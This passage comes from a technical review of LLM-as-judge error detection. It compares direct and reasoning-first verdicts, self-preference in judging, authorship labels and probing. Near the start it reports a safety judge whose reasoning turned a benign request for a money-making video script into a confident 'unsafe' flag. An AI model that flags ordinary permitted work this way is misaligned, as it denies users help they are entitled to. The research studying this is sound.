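The averages in the table weight each dataset by its size, and HaluEval makes up about two thirds of the items. Direct verdicts had the higher C at F = 1% on HaluEval for every judge, but results on the other datasets are more mixed. When each dataset counts equally, QwQ-32B's C at F = 1% is 29.7% for direct verdicts and 28.8% with reasoning, and DeepSeek-R1's is 30.0% and 30.2%. Lynx-8B still does clearly worse with reasoning, dropping from 32.5% to 22.7%. Chegini and colleagues describe the pattern as consistent across models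 and datasets, but direct verdicts were ahead in only 44 of the 60 combinations.

Results at F = 1% also depend on very few answers. The five smaller datasets have roughly 500 to 750 correct answers each, so the limit allows five to seven false alarms. A handful of wrong answers mislabelled as correct could use up that limit, which would most hurt the results of a judge that confidently recognised them as wrong. Nearly all of Lynx-70B's results on FinanceBench, a set of questions about company accounts, are identical to Lynx-8B's, which looks like a copying error.

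### Confident mistakes

To see how a false alarm develops, Chegini and colleagues stopped the reasoning after each token and measured the probability of a flag. Their most detailed example comes from a parallel set of tests on unsafe text, in which a user asked for a script for a one-minute video about making money with AI tools. The judge, Llama-3-8B, initially gave a 9% probability that the request was unsafe. The model then generated reasoning that the topic might attract people vulnerable to get-rich-quick schemes, and by the end of the reasoning the probability had risen to 99%.

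When averaged over many false alarms, the probability of a flag climbed in the same way, including for Llama-3-8B on two of the hallucination datasets. But these averages cover only correct answers that the judge ended up flagging, and any that started below 50% had to climb to be flagged. We therefore can't infer from the averages whether reasoning makes a judge more likely to flag correct answers in general.

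Counts of how verdicts changed, published for two of the judges, answer that question better. For Llama-3-8B, reasoning created 930 new false alarms across the six hallucination datasets and removed only 14. For Qwen2.5-14B, it created 324 and removed 687. These are the resulting rates:

| Judge | Verdict | C | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Direct | 34.9% | 2.8% | 1.5 | 1.1 |
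| Llama-3-8B | Reasoning-first | 59.9% | 14.7% | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Direct | 78.4% | 20.9% | 1.6 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Reasoning-first | 76.5% | 16.2% | 1.7 | 0.1 |

Reasoning made Llama-3-8B more accurate even though its discrimination got slightly worse, because its direct verdicts had flagged answers far too rarely. In the safety tests, reasoning instead lowered both rates for the same model, C from 69.5% to 52.3% and F from 12.9% to 5.3%. So reasoning can shift the criterion in either direction, even within one model.

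Reasoning also pushes scores towards 0 and 1. In the safety tests, a fine-tuned Llama-3-8B gave many direct scores between 0.3 and 0.7, especially when it was wrong. After reasoning, most of its scores were below 0.1 or above 0.9, whether it was right or wrong. QwQ-32B's scores on the hallucination datasets also moved closer to 0 and 1 after reasoning.

Bunching scores near 0 and 1 does harm only if it changes the order of the answers. If every score moved towards 0 or 1 but the order stayed the same, each threshold on the old scores would have an equivalent on the new ones, and C and F would be unchanged. Bunching does harm when correct answers that the judge mistakenly scored as likely hallucinations move up among the wrong answers it had already flagged.

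On HaluEval, QwQ-32B with reasoning caught 78.1% of wrong answers at the default threshold and flagged 59 in every 1,000 correct ones. Raising the threshold until it flagged only 10 in 1,000 correct answers cut the share of wrong answers caught to 45.9%, because many of the correct answers it had flagged scored as high as the wrong ones. When the model gave its verdict without reasoning, it caught 66.2% of wrong answers at the same rate of 10 in 1,000, because the correct answers it flagged by mistake more often had middling scores, which a high threshold excludes.

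*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) supports the same conclusion, though its judges assessed other models' answers. It compared the single most likely judgement with an average of all possible judgements, weighted by probability. The average was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases. With averaging, judging without reasoning did better than judging with reasoning in 30 of 40 cases. If reasoning makes nearly every judgement close to certain, the average will differ little from the most likely judgement.

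### Where reasoning helped, and where both rates may have got worse

CovidQA, a set of questions about the coronavirus, is the clearest exception to the pattern. Reasoning raised QwQ-32B's C at F = 1% from 26.6% to 70.6%, and its accuracy from 85.1% to 94.8%. DeepSeek-R1 and K2-Think improved by similar amounts. Chegini and colleagues point out that with reasoning, QwQ-32B's F was only 2.4% at the default threshold, so the threshold needed little adjustment to bring F down to 1%.

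That explanation fits Lynx-8B less well, because its F with reasoning on CovidQA was also low, at 4.2%. Reasoning lowered its C at F = 1% from 68.8% to 57.4%, but raised its C at F = 3% from 75.0% to 93.6%. A few confident mistakes seem to explain why the two results differ.

On PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research, reasoning lowered accuracy for seven of the ten judges. QwQ-32B's accuracy fell from 89.6% to 83.7%, and its C at F = 1% fell from 54.0% to 23.6%.

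When accuracy falls, both rates may have worsened, but the published tables don't show whether they did. They give C and F at the default threshold for Lynx-8B and QwQ-32B, and only with reasoning. Accuracy must fall if both rates worsen. It fell in 22 of the 60 combinations of judge and dataset, so both rates can't have worsened in the other 38.

Lynx-8B's accuracy fell with reasoning only on RAGTruth, where about 18% of the answers are wrong. Its direct verdicts were 88.0% accurate there, so it must have flagged fewer than 15% of the correct answers (F), even if it caught all the wrong ones (C). When the threshold was set to make F 15%, C was 72.5%. C therefore can't have been higher than that at the default threshold, and given the accuracy, F can't have been above about 9%. With reasoning, C was 75.6% and F was 12.2%, so both rates rose. Similar arithmetic makes it very unlikely that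 C fell and F rose for QwQ-32B on RAGTruth, where C seems to have risen from at most 63% to 81%.

It is unclear whether reasoning made both C and F worse for QwQ-32B on PubMedQA. Half of the answers there are wrong, so a direct accuracy of 89.6% means that C was 79.2 points above F. Direct F was therefore at most 20.8%, and reasoning raised it to 27.6%. Direct C was between 79.2% and 100%. C with reasoning was 95.0%, so reasoning lowered C only if direct C was above that.

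Both rates could have got worse in the remaining 20 combinations, but this isn't confirmed for any of them, and in half of them accuracy fell by less than 2 points. Pooled over all six datasets, both rates rose for Llama-3-8B and fell for Qwen2.5-14B.

### Remedies

Asking the judge to be more certain before it flags can reduce confident mistakes. Chegini and colleagues tried this only in their safety tests, with required certainty levels from 60% to 99%. On ToxicChat, a set of real user requests, requiring 90% certainty when the models reasoned first raised C at F = 1% from 21.5% to 40.1% for QwQ-32B and from 35.9% to 55.0% for K2-Think. Direct verdicts still did better overall.

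Making the judge argue both sides before its verdict helped less. On another safety dataset, Llama-3-8B's C at F = 1% was 44.0% when it gave a verdict directly and 15.9% when it used ordinary reasoning first. Having it list reasons for and against a flag raised C to about 21%, so one-sided reasoning explains only a small part of the loss.

Averaging the direct and reasoning-first scores worked better, and this test did use the hallucination datasets. QwQ-32B's C at F = 1% was 58.0% with averaging, 51.8% with direct verdicts alone and 39.2% with reasoning-first verdicts alone. Its accuracy with averaging was 86.0%, about the same as with reasoning alone. DeepSeek-R1's C rose to 55.9%.

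Averaging the two scores could combine the strengths of both. When the reasoning-first score is close to 0 or 1, it almost always determines which side of 0.5 the average falls on, so accuracy hardly changes. Among answers that all score close to 1 after reasoning, the direct score determines the order, so a correct answer reaches the top only if both its scores are high.

Averaging doesn't always improve the results. On DROP, which tests reasoning about numbers in a text, DeepSeek-R1's C at F = 1% was 14.6% with reasoning and 8.0% with the average. Averaging also requires two judgements for every answer.

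Chegini and colleagues tested stated confidence on the safety datasets and found it much worse than token probabilities at low F:

| QwQ-32B, safety tests | C at F = 1%, direct | C at F = 1%, reasoning-first |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 30.6% | 16.8% |
| Stated confidence | 10.0% | 15.5% |

On several datasets, stated confidence caught nothing at F = 1%. The suspected cause is that the model uses too few distinct numbers. If 3% of the safe texts share the highest confidence value, no threshold can flag just 1% of them. Stated confidence and the token score mostly ranked texts in a similar order, with correlations above 0.8, so the problem is mainly at the top of the range. Reasoning improved stated confidence but made the token score worse.

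### Reasoning inside the answer

All of these comparisons keep the answers fixed. Cheng and colleagues instead added step-by-step reasoning to the answers and measured how well existing detectors picked out the model's natural errors.

After reasoning, the models made fewer mistakes but assigned higher probabilities to the wrong answers they still gave. On MMLU, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B's accuracy rose from 54.6% to 77.4%. The entropy of its answer probabilities, which is high when probability is spread across several options, fell by 87%. The AUROC of those probabilities dropped from 71.8% to 64.2%. Wrong options tended to have lower probabilities than correct ones before reasoning, but both were usually high afterwards.

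Cheng and colleagues then combined eight detectors with four models, four datasets, three reasoning prompts and two ways of deciding which answers were correct. Reasoning lowered AUROC in 440 of the 768 combinations (57%). Some of these drops may reflect a change in the models' errors rather than in the detectors.

They report that detectors that ask the model for its opinion suffered most. Their counts support this for one of the two such detectors, which asks the model whether further samples of its answer agree with the original. Its AUROC fell in 68 of 96 combinations. The other asks the model how certain it is, and the totals for the remaining seven imply that its AUROC fell in only 42 of 96. It can still fail badly on a single question. When asked for Walter Matthau's first film, a model wrote that it was relying on IMDb and Wikipedia, gave a wrong answer, and raised its stated certainty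 from 0.2 to 1.0.

Detectors that compare several samples held up better. EigenScore, which measures how much the samples differ in meaning, lost AUROC in 48 of 96 combinations, no more than chance would produce. In the Matthau example, 3 of the 15 samples gave the right film, so EigenScore still had some disagreement to detect.

*The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) found a similar split in models that answer questions about images. Reasoning usually worsened the calibration of token probabilities, but it improved the calibration of agreement between samples in all 16 model-dataset combinations that allowed the comparison.

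A detector that treats uncertainty as a sign of error can do worse than chance. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), the reasoning version of Qwen3-4B was less uncertain in reasoning that contained an error than in sound reasoning. Using its highest entropy to find errors gave an AUROC of 0.308, well below the 0.5 expected by chance.

### Stated confidence after forced reasoning

Other evidence suggests that reasoning can make a model's confidence more informative. Podolak and Verma put 270 questions to DeepSeek R1-32B and asked it to answer each one and then state its confidence from 0% to 100%. They controlled how long it reasoned before answering, adding the word "Wait" to make it continue when it would have stopped early.

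Without reasoning, the stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.56, little better than chance. With 100 to 500 tokens of reasoning, the AUROC rose to 0.80, and the share of correct answers rose from 41% to 63%. Average confidence stayed at about 95% for correct answers and fell to about 80% for wrong ones.

The answers also changed, so the overall figures can't show whether judging improved or the errors were just different. On the 126 questions that only required recalling a fact, about 200 tokens of reasoning raised accuracy only from 51% to 53%, but AUROC rose from 0.66 to 0.84. A change in the errors is unlikely to explain such a large gain.

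Podolak and Verma think the reasoning helps by bringing up alternative answers. They compared it with semantic entropy, which samples ten separate answers, groups those with the same meaning, and measures how spread out the groups are. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.89 on the factual questions and used about as many tokens in total as the reasoning. In another test, a separate model that saw only the reasoning could largely reproduce DeepSeek's stated confidence.

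These results are compatible with those of Chegini and colleagues, who also found that reasoning raised the AUROC of the token score for seven of their ten judges and made stated confidence work better at F = 1%. Podolak and Verma don't report catch rates at low F, where confident mistakes reduce them most. The average confidence of 80% on wrong answers suggests that many confident mistakes remained.

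Longer reasoning may also affect weaker models differently. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) found that on questions designed to trip up a reasoner, small models could become more confident as they reasoned longer without becoming correct more often to match. The paper presents this as an observation, not a general law.

### Self-checks without reasoning

How much reasoning helps depends partly on how good the direct verdict is, which varies widely. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, Phalod (2026) had five small open models pick answers to multiple-choice questions and then judge their own picks with a one-word "True" or "False". The study didn't test verdicts given after reasoning. It compared the one-word verdicts with the probability that the model had given its chosen option, averaged over the option's tokens so that long options weren't penalised.

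| Model | ARC-Challenge: option probability | ARC-Challenge: self-check | TruthfulQA: option probability | TruthfulQA: self-check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.555 | 0.886 | 0.593 | 0.667 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.557 | 0.765 | 0.611 | 0.548 |
| Phi-2 | 0.547 | 0.759 | 0.590 | 0.608 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.484 | 0.525 | 0.562 | 0.363 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 0.511 | 0.463 | 0.614 | 0.494 |

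The figures are AUROCs. On ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, the self-check was a large improvement for three of the models. If Qwen2.5-7B answers only the questions it is most confident about, and at most 10% of its answers can be wrong, it can answer 46% of the questions when confidence is measured by the self-check and under 1% when it is measured by the option probability.

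The self-check was much less reliable on TruthfulQA, whose questions are about common misconceptions. TinyLlama rated its correct answers as more suspect than its wrong ones. Rewording the check as an audit raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's AUROC from 0.548 to 0.620 on TruthfulQA but barely changed it on ARC-Challenge. A model that has learned a misconception may favor the false answer both when choosing an answer and when checking it. Phalod offers a similar interpretation but warns that the two datasets differ in many other ways.

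DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B did poorly on both datasets, although its developers trained it to reason. It got 27.8% of the ARC-Challenge questions right, about what guessing among four options would achieve. Phalod's method scores the options directly, without letting the model reason first, so the result is weak evidence of how well the model judges when it can reason.

The self-check also compares less favorably with a different baseline, the sum of an option's token log-probabilities rather than their average. For Qwen2.5-7B, this baseline had an AUROC of 0.753 on ARC-Challenge, which the self-check beat, and 0.742 on TruthfulQA, which it didn't. The comparison isn't exact because the baseline sometimes picks different answers, but the baseline needs no second pass through the model.

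Direct self-checks did badly on questions about tables, even for larger models. *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026) asked three models in a separate turn whether their answers were correct, and the AUROCs were only 0.51 to 0.61. Google's Gemini had an AUROC of 0.507 on the self-check, compared with 0.812 for the confidence it stated in words.

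## Experiments that vary who wrote the answer or what reasoning is shown with it

A model could be worse at judging its own answers than other models' answers for several reasons. The gap in knowledge that caused a mistake may also keep the model from spotting it. The model may judge an answer more leniently when the conversation presents that answer as its own. Or its mistakes may be hard for any judge to spot because it writes well.

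These causes should affect the error rates differently. A gap in knowledge should mainly lower the catch rate C, and so reduce discrimination. Leniency towards answers labelled as the judge's own should lower both C and the false-alarm rate F, which is a shift in the criterion. A strong writer's mistakes should lower C for every judge. To tell the causes apart, researchers can have several judges check several writers' answers with the names removed, or keep an answer fixed and change only its apparent author.

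### Judging answers with the writer's name removed

Jin and colleagues collected 20,394 wrong answers that six open models had given to 4,646 questions about medical images. Each model then judged all the answers, which gave 122,364 verdicts. The errors were natural, and the prompt did not say who had written the answer.

Comparing acceptance rates directly could mislead, because some judges accept nearly everything and some writers make more plausible mistakes. The researchers therefore fitted a statistical model that accounts for both effects and estimates any remaining difference when a model judges its own answers. They report this difference as an odds ratio, where the odds are the chance of accepting an answer divided by the chance of flagging it. The last column of this table shows what each ratio would mean for a wrong answer that the judge would have a 50% chance of accepting if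 another model had written it.

| Judge | Odds ratio for its own errors | 95% interval | 50% acceptance becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lingshu-7B | 2.32 | 2.06–2.62 | 70% |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 2.37 | 2.11–2.67 | 70% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 3.17 | 2.81–3.58 | 76% |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 4.36 | 3.63–5.25 | 81% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 5.38 | 4.68–6.19 | 84% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 8.53 | 7.37–9.87 | 90% |

The judge saw no explicit label, so a label can't explain why all six ratios are above 1. The judge must have responded to something in the answer itself, such as a familiar style or a mistake it would also make.

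This experiment contained no correct answers, so it can't show whether the judges were worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones or just more lenient. A smaller experiment, with 1,200 answers and 7,200 verdicts, used equal numbers of correct and wrong answers. On average, the judges accepted their own wrong answers 17.6 percentage points more often than other models' wrong answers, and their own correct answers 10.5 points more often. C and F were therefore both lower when a model judged its own answers, which is mainly a shift in the criterion.

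Jin and colleagues point out that judges' preference for their own answers was 7.1 points stronger when the answers were wrong (95% interval 2.2 to 12.0), so general self-preference can't fully explain it. But percentage points are an awkward scale here, because a judge that already accepts most correct answers has little room to accept more. On the odds scale, the preference was stronger for wrong answers in only two of the six judges, and none of the differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Gemma-4 provides most of the evidence that judges are also worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones when the answers are their own. It favoured its own wrong answers by 36 points and its own correct ones by 10.

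### Shared gaps in knowledge

If a model's mistake comes from a gap in its knowledge, it should make the same mistake again. Jin and colleagues took 1,503 wrong answers and had the model that wrote them answer each question again without seeing its first attempt. Only 8.3% of the new answers were correct. Another 75.7% repeated the original error or were compatible with it, and the remaining 16.0% were different errors or unclear.

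The probability r of repeating a mistake was therefore about 76%, higher than the 26–62% in Shen and Yao's tests, where only the second attempt used reasoning.

With r this high, a judge that solves the question again and compares the two answers should miss most of its own errors. In the full test, it missed even more than expected. Averaged over five datasets, C was 27% for the ordinary verdict, slightly below the paper's headline figure of 29%, and 10% when the judge compared the answer with a fresh one. The balanced accuracies imply that F also fell, from about 16% to 5%. Both pairs of rates give a d′ of about 0.4, so answering the question again made the judges flag fewer answers but no better or worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

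Another experiment gave the judges the missing knowledge directly. Each question was whether the centre of a marked region lay to the left or right of an image's midpoint, or above or below it. The researchers made up the answers, and five judges gave 400 verdicts per condition on 40 images. The judges were right 48% of the time with no extra information, 57% when the prompt included the coordinate that settled the question, and 44% when it included the other coordinate, which was true but irrelevant.

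The relevant fact helped, but the judges still failed on more than four in ten cases, even though it nearly gave them the answer. Some of those failures were outputs with no readable verdict. These small models may often lack both the relevant fact and the ability to use it.

Jin and colleagues built a longer procedure, MirageCheck, to obtain such facts from the image. After a judge accepts an answer, the model solves the question again and writes a neutral question to distinguish between the two answers. It then examines the image with both answers hidden and records an observation. A final step picks the answer that fits the observation, with no information about which answer came first.

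MirageCheck raised average C from 27% to 60%, but it also raised F from about 16% to 38%. d′ increased only from about 0.4 to 0.6, while c fell from 0.8 to almost zero. Discrimination improved somewhat, but most of the improvement in catching errors came from flagging more answers.

That can still be useful when a model revises its own work. Over five rounds of revision guided by ordinary verdicts, average accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6%, because the model kept mistakes it had accepted and changed some correct answers. With MirageCheck, accuracy ended at 41.3%, so the procedure prevented the decline but added almost no correct answers.

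### The strength of the writer

The largest of these comparisons is *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), in which 15 models answered 4,444 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and logical reasoning. Fourteen were open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, and the other was GPT-4o. Each model then judged eight answers per problem from each of the 15 models, including itself, or about 533,000 answers in all. The errors were made naturally rather than planted, and each judge reasoned before giving its verdict, but models judged their own answers in only one of every 15 pairings of writer and judge.

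Judges flagged more correct answers (a higher F) on harder problems, meaning those the 15 models solved less often, but C showed no consistent trend. Zhou and colleagues found that judges often wrote their own solution and compared it with the proposed one. On hard problems, the judge's own solution contained a mistake in 39.1% of the false alarms.

This is good evidence that models answer the question again and compare the two answers, even when the prompt doesn't give them a reference answer. If they do, F should rise with difficulty, because the judge reaches the correct answer less often on harder questions. C is determined by the judge's chance of repeating the writer's mistake, which doesn't have to change with difficulty.

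The writer's strength mainly affected C. When Qwen2.5-72B judged mathematics answers, it caught 68% of the errors by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B, a much stronger solver. The comparison used only problems that every writer had got wrong at least once, so the gap isn't just due to strong models failing on different problems. The same pattern appeared for nearly all the judges and in all three subject areas.

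Stronger writers made fewer surface errors, such as contradicting themselves. Their wrong solutions more often followed consistently from an early mistake, such as a missed case. Mislabelled answers could also contribute. If a benchmark's official answer is wrong, a correct solution is marked wrong, and a judge that accepts it appears to have missed an error. Strong models make fewer real errors, so these cases would make up a larger share of their apparent errors.

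F also fell slightly as writers got stronger, so a more lenient criterion could explain part of the drop in C, but probably not all of it. If F had been 10% on Llama's answers, it would have to be about 0.3% on Qwen3's for d′ to stay the same. Judges therefore seem worse at telling a strong writer's wrong answers from its correct ones, whether or not the writer is also the judge.

For this reason, a weak model can gain more from a judge than a strong one can. On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma-2-27B was 10.3 points more accurate than Gemma-2-9B. After GPT-4o filtered out the answers it judged wrong, the gap shrank to 2.5 points.

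A stronger judge helps too, but not equally on all problems. On medium-difficulty problems, balanced accuracy rose almost linearly with the judge's own problem-solving ability. On hard mathematics problems it levelled off at about 65%, and on hard logic problems it was below 50%, worse than guessing.

*Hard2Verify* allows a similar comparison with stronger models. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote 200 solutions to 80 recent olympiad problems. Human experts then marked each of the 1,860 steps and found 780 of them wrong, counting any step that relied on an earlier mistake. The same three models judged the steps, with these overall results:

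| Judge | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 78.7% | 5.7% | 2.4 | 0.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.6% | 11.9% | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 43.7% | 2.5% | 1.8 | 1.1 |

All three judges caught Claude's errors most easily, and Claude was the weakest writer. Gemini and GPT-5 each caught a smaller share of the errors in Gemini's steps than in any other model's. Gemini's low catch rate on its own errors therefore seems to have more to do with the errors than with self-preference.

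The false alarms fit self-preference better. GPT-5 and Gemini were more likely to accept correct steps when they had written them. Gemini flagged 7.1% of its own correct steps and 14.9% of GPT-5's. Since Gemini also caught fewer of its own errors, it probably applied a more lenient criterion to its own work. With only three writers, though, it is hard to rule out differences in how clearly each one explains a correct step.

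More reasoning before the verdict also helped on this test. Raising gpt-oss-120B from its lowest to its highest reasoning setting increased the harmonic mean of C and 1 − F from 61.5% to 74.6%, though this combined score doesn't show which rate improved. A majority vote over up to 16 short judgements barely helped the smaller gpt-oss-20B, so the benefit seems to come from longer reasoning and not just from more computation.

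### Changing only the apparent author

Two studies from June 2026 kept the text fixed and changed who appeared to have written it. This is possible because chat models receive a conversation as a series of turns, labelled "assistant" for the model's own words and "user" for the other person's.

In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) put the same answer in either an assistant turn or a user turn and measured the model's confidence that the answer was correct. They used P(True), a stated percentage, and a seven-point scale from "very low" to "very high", none of which involved written reasoning.

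Their main test used MMLU questions and six open models. Nearly all the accuracy figures are exact multiples of 1/285, so there were probably 285 questions, five from each of MMLU's 57 subjects. The researchers presented all four options in turn as the model's answer, so most of these were not answers the model would have chosen. They also tested mathematics problems (GSM8K), TruthfulQA and MMLU questions without the options. This table shows how many percentage points higher confidence was when the answer appeared as the model's own:

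| Test | P(True) | Stated percentage | Seven-point scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, six open models | 15.8 | 18.1 | 26.8 |
| GSM8K, six open models | 19.5 | 10.1 | 13.5 |
| TruthfulQA, six open models | 9.4 | 8.0 | 10.9 |
| MMLU without options, six open models | 7.5 | 16.5 | 19.6 |
| MMLU, GPT-5.2 | 7.6 | 11.2 | 22.2 |

The size of the effect varied widely. On the seven-point scale for MMLU, confidence shifted by 41.6 points for Qwen3-4B and 2.5 points for Llama-3.1-70B. Sycophancy, the known tendency of models to agree with the user, would have had the opposite effect, raising confidence in the user's answers.

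For the two stated measures, the wording changed along with the position. The assistant version asked about "your answer" and the user version about "the answer". Both changes indicate to the model who wrote the answer, so they fit the purpose of the experiment, but the experiment doesn't show which matters more.

Confidence rose for both correct and wrong answers. With a fixed threshold for flagging, C and F would both fall, just as they would under a more lenient criterion. The effect on discrimination is less clear. The rise was most visible among wrong options that the model had firmly rejected when the user gave them. Confidence in some of these rose from near zero to as much as 60%, which could bring it closer to the model's confidence in the correct options.

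Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend presenting a model's answer as the user's, because this improved calibration. The improvement doesn't show that models became better at telling wrong answers from correct ones. Three quarters of the options in the main test were wrong by design, and the models were overconfident in general, so anything that lowered confidence in every option would have improved calibration there. The recommendation may still be sound, since calibration also improved on the other tests.

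In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) planted a false claim, such as "5 × 16 = 96", in the middle of a model's private reasoning and asked the model to audit that reasoning. In other versions, an exact copy of the claim also appeared as a user message, a calculator's output or a stored memory. They counted the error as caught only if the model named the claim and rejected it.

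They tested nine models in 12 combinations of model and task, with 30 problems in each. On every problem, the model had failed to correct the planted error when it wasn't asked to audit. In 10 of the 12 combinations, at least one of the outside labels significantly raised the catch rate, and the significant gains ranged from 23 to 93 percentage points. For Llama-3.3-70B on logic puzzles, the rate rose from zero to 93% when the claim appeared as a user message. GPT-4o's rate on mathematics rose from 40% to 90%.

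Qwen2.5-72B's catch rate was 17% with a single copy of the claim, 23% when a second copy appeared inside its own thoughts, and 70% when the second copy was labelled as memory. This suggests that the increase to 70% did not come mainly from repetition drawing attention to the claim.

The wording of the label mattered as much as the role. Plain brackets around the copy gave 33%, and a system message with the meaningless tag "xqzy" gave 30%. Replacing that tag with the word "memory" gave 70%. For this model, an outside role with a meaningless tag did no better than plain brackets, although Chen, Su and colleagues attribute the failure to correct errors largely to the role label. The model seems to need a meaningful description of where the claim came from.

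A model can also fail to name the error without being fooled by it. Qwen2.5-72B reached the correct final answer in 77% of cases when the error was in its own thoughts, and in 80% when it was labelled as memory. It often worked out the right value without mentioning the wrong one. The researchers attribute this to models not being used to treating their own thoughts as claims they can reject.

The experiment contained no correct claims, so F is unknown, and the higher C could come from better discrimination or from a readiness to reject anything with an outside label. Models adopted planted errors from outside at most 3.3% of the time, which the paper suggests means false alarms would be rare. This rate measures how often models believe false claims, not how often they reject true ones. A judge that distrusted every outside claim would adopt very few errors but raise many false alarms.

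The gains were smaller or absent for models that already caught most of the errors. DeepSeek-R1 caught every error under every label, but it was tested on only 10 to 13 problems per condition. Reasoning models may therefore depend less on the label, although Qwen3-30B, which also reasoned, improved from 53% to 83%.

Together with Jin and colleagues' results, these experiments suggest that the label and the content have separate effects. Models favoured their own errors without a label identifying the writer, and adding a label made them more lenient towards the same text. Both effects are likely in ordinary self-judgement within one conversation.

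### Showing the judge an account of how the answer was checked

A judge may also see a description of how the writer reached and checked the answer, which could make it more likely to accept the answer or more likely to reject it. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested which happens with five models and 19 tasks. The researchers built the answers themselves, so the errors were not ones that the judges or any other model had made naturally.

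In one task, a user wants a French restaurant in Nashville with good food, good service and low prices. The judge sees four restaurants, seven excerpts from customer reviews and an assistant's recommendation. The correct version recommends Le Sel. The wrong version recommends Chateau West, which is too expensive. One review complains about an "$80 substandard meal for two".

The recommendation came with no account of the reasoning, a four-step summary, a detailed check of each requirement, or the detailed check plus a claim to have re-examined one particular requirement. When the recommendation was wrong, that claim was false. The researchers wrote the accounts from templates, so every judge saw the same text.

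They also varied whether the review excerpts had labels naming the restaurant. With or without a label, every excerpt showed its topic and whether it was positive or negative. They ran each combination three times, which gave 4,551 usable verdicts.

The judges caught 99.3% of the wrong recommendations with no account and 100% with the longest one. In 98% of these catches, they named the requirement that the recommendation actually violated. F changed much more, as this table shows for each judge with no account and with the longest one:

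| Judge | F, reviews unlabelled | F, reviews labelled |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 58% → 96% | 25% → 65% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 53% → 75% | 26% → 54% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 37% → 58% | 5% → 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 22% → 30% | little change |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 26% → 37% | little change |

Labels reduced false alarms because, without them, the judge couldn't tell whether a complaint was about the recommended restaurant or another one. The judge gave not being able to tell as its reason in about 60% of the false alarms on unlabelled reviews, and in none of those on labelled reviews.

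For the three open models, longer accounts still raised F when the reviews had labels. About half of these remaining false alarms came from judges that counted a requirement as failed unless there was positive proof it had been met. A detailed account makes more claims that such a judge can find unproven. Length alone doesn't explain the effect, because the longest account produced no more false alarms overall than the slightly shorter detailed one.

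The two Claude models were much steadier. Both come from Anthropic and also differ from the other models in size and training, so the experiment can't show why. The confidence reported by the worst judge, Qwen3-Next-80B, didn't help identify its mistakes. It averaged 94.4 out of 100 when the model rejected a correct recommendation and 94.9 when it accepted a correct one.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues interpret the results as a shift in the criterion. With unlabelled reviews, the average criterion (c) across the judges fell from −0.94 to −1.58 as the accounts grew longer, while average sensitivity (d′) stayed between about 2.3 and 2.7. Accuracy dropped from 80% to 70%, entirely because of the extra false alarms.

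Those figures are weaker evidence of stable discrimination than they appear, because C was already close to 100%. For Qwen3-Next-80B's d′ to stay the same while F rose from 58% to 96%, a C of 99% would have to rise to about 99.995%. The judge gave only 57 verdicts on wrong recommendations in each condition, far too few to detect such a change. The longer accounts may have lowered the judge's threshold for flagging any recommendation, or they may have made correct recommendations look more suspicious and so harder to tell from wrong ones, and these results could not distinguish the two.

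The high catch rate also depends on how the researchers built the tasks. Each wrong recommendation broke just one requirement, and the review that disproved it was always shown. The experiment shows that an account of careful checking doesn't make these judges ignore evidence they can see. A model judging its own natural errors often has no such evidence, and a confident account might then lower C as well.

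## Measurements of what the model represents about its own errors

A model may accept its own wrong answer because it has no information that contradicts the answer, or because it has relevant information but doesn't use it in its verdict. Both cases lower the catch rate C, but they need different remedies. Researchers distinguish them by measuring the model's internal activity and sometimes altering it.

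### Probes and interventions

As a language model processes a text, each of its layers computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Each of Gemma 3 27B's 62 layers computes 5,376 numbers per token. A *linear probe* is a classifier trained on these numbers. It multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability, for example that the answer is wrong. Researchers fit the weights on labelled examples and test the probe on others.

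A successful probe shows that a weighted sum of the activations can extract the information, but not that the model uses it. The probe may also be picking up something else that tends to accompany errors. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, trained probes to predict which logical conclusions written by small models were correct. Many of the wrong conclusions were just fragments. For a model with 4 billion parameters, the probe's AUROC was 0.818, but ten features of the visible text, such as its length and completeness, gave 0.947.

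A probe can also detect an error without predicting its consequences. In the arithmetic tests of *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, probes identified problems with a planted mistake almost perfectly, with AUROCs above 0.98, but were close to chance at predicting whether the mistake would make the final answer wrong.

A *causal intervention* changes a model's activations during a run and measures the effect on its output. In *activation patching*, the experimenter damages the input so that the model fails at the task, then restores the original activations at one token and one layer. If the model recovers, those activations carry enough of the lost information to correct the output. In *ablation*, the experimenter replaces activations in an undamaged run with an average. If the output gets worse, it depended on those activations.

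If ablating a signal has no effect, the model may still use that signal, because another token can carry a copy. A large drop in performance may not mean the model normally uses the signal either, since ablation can produce combinations of activations that never occur in normal use.

### Gemma's verdicts on its own trivia answers

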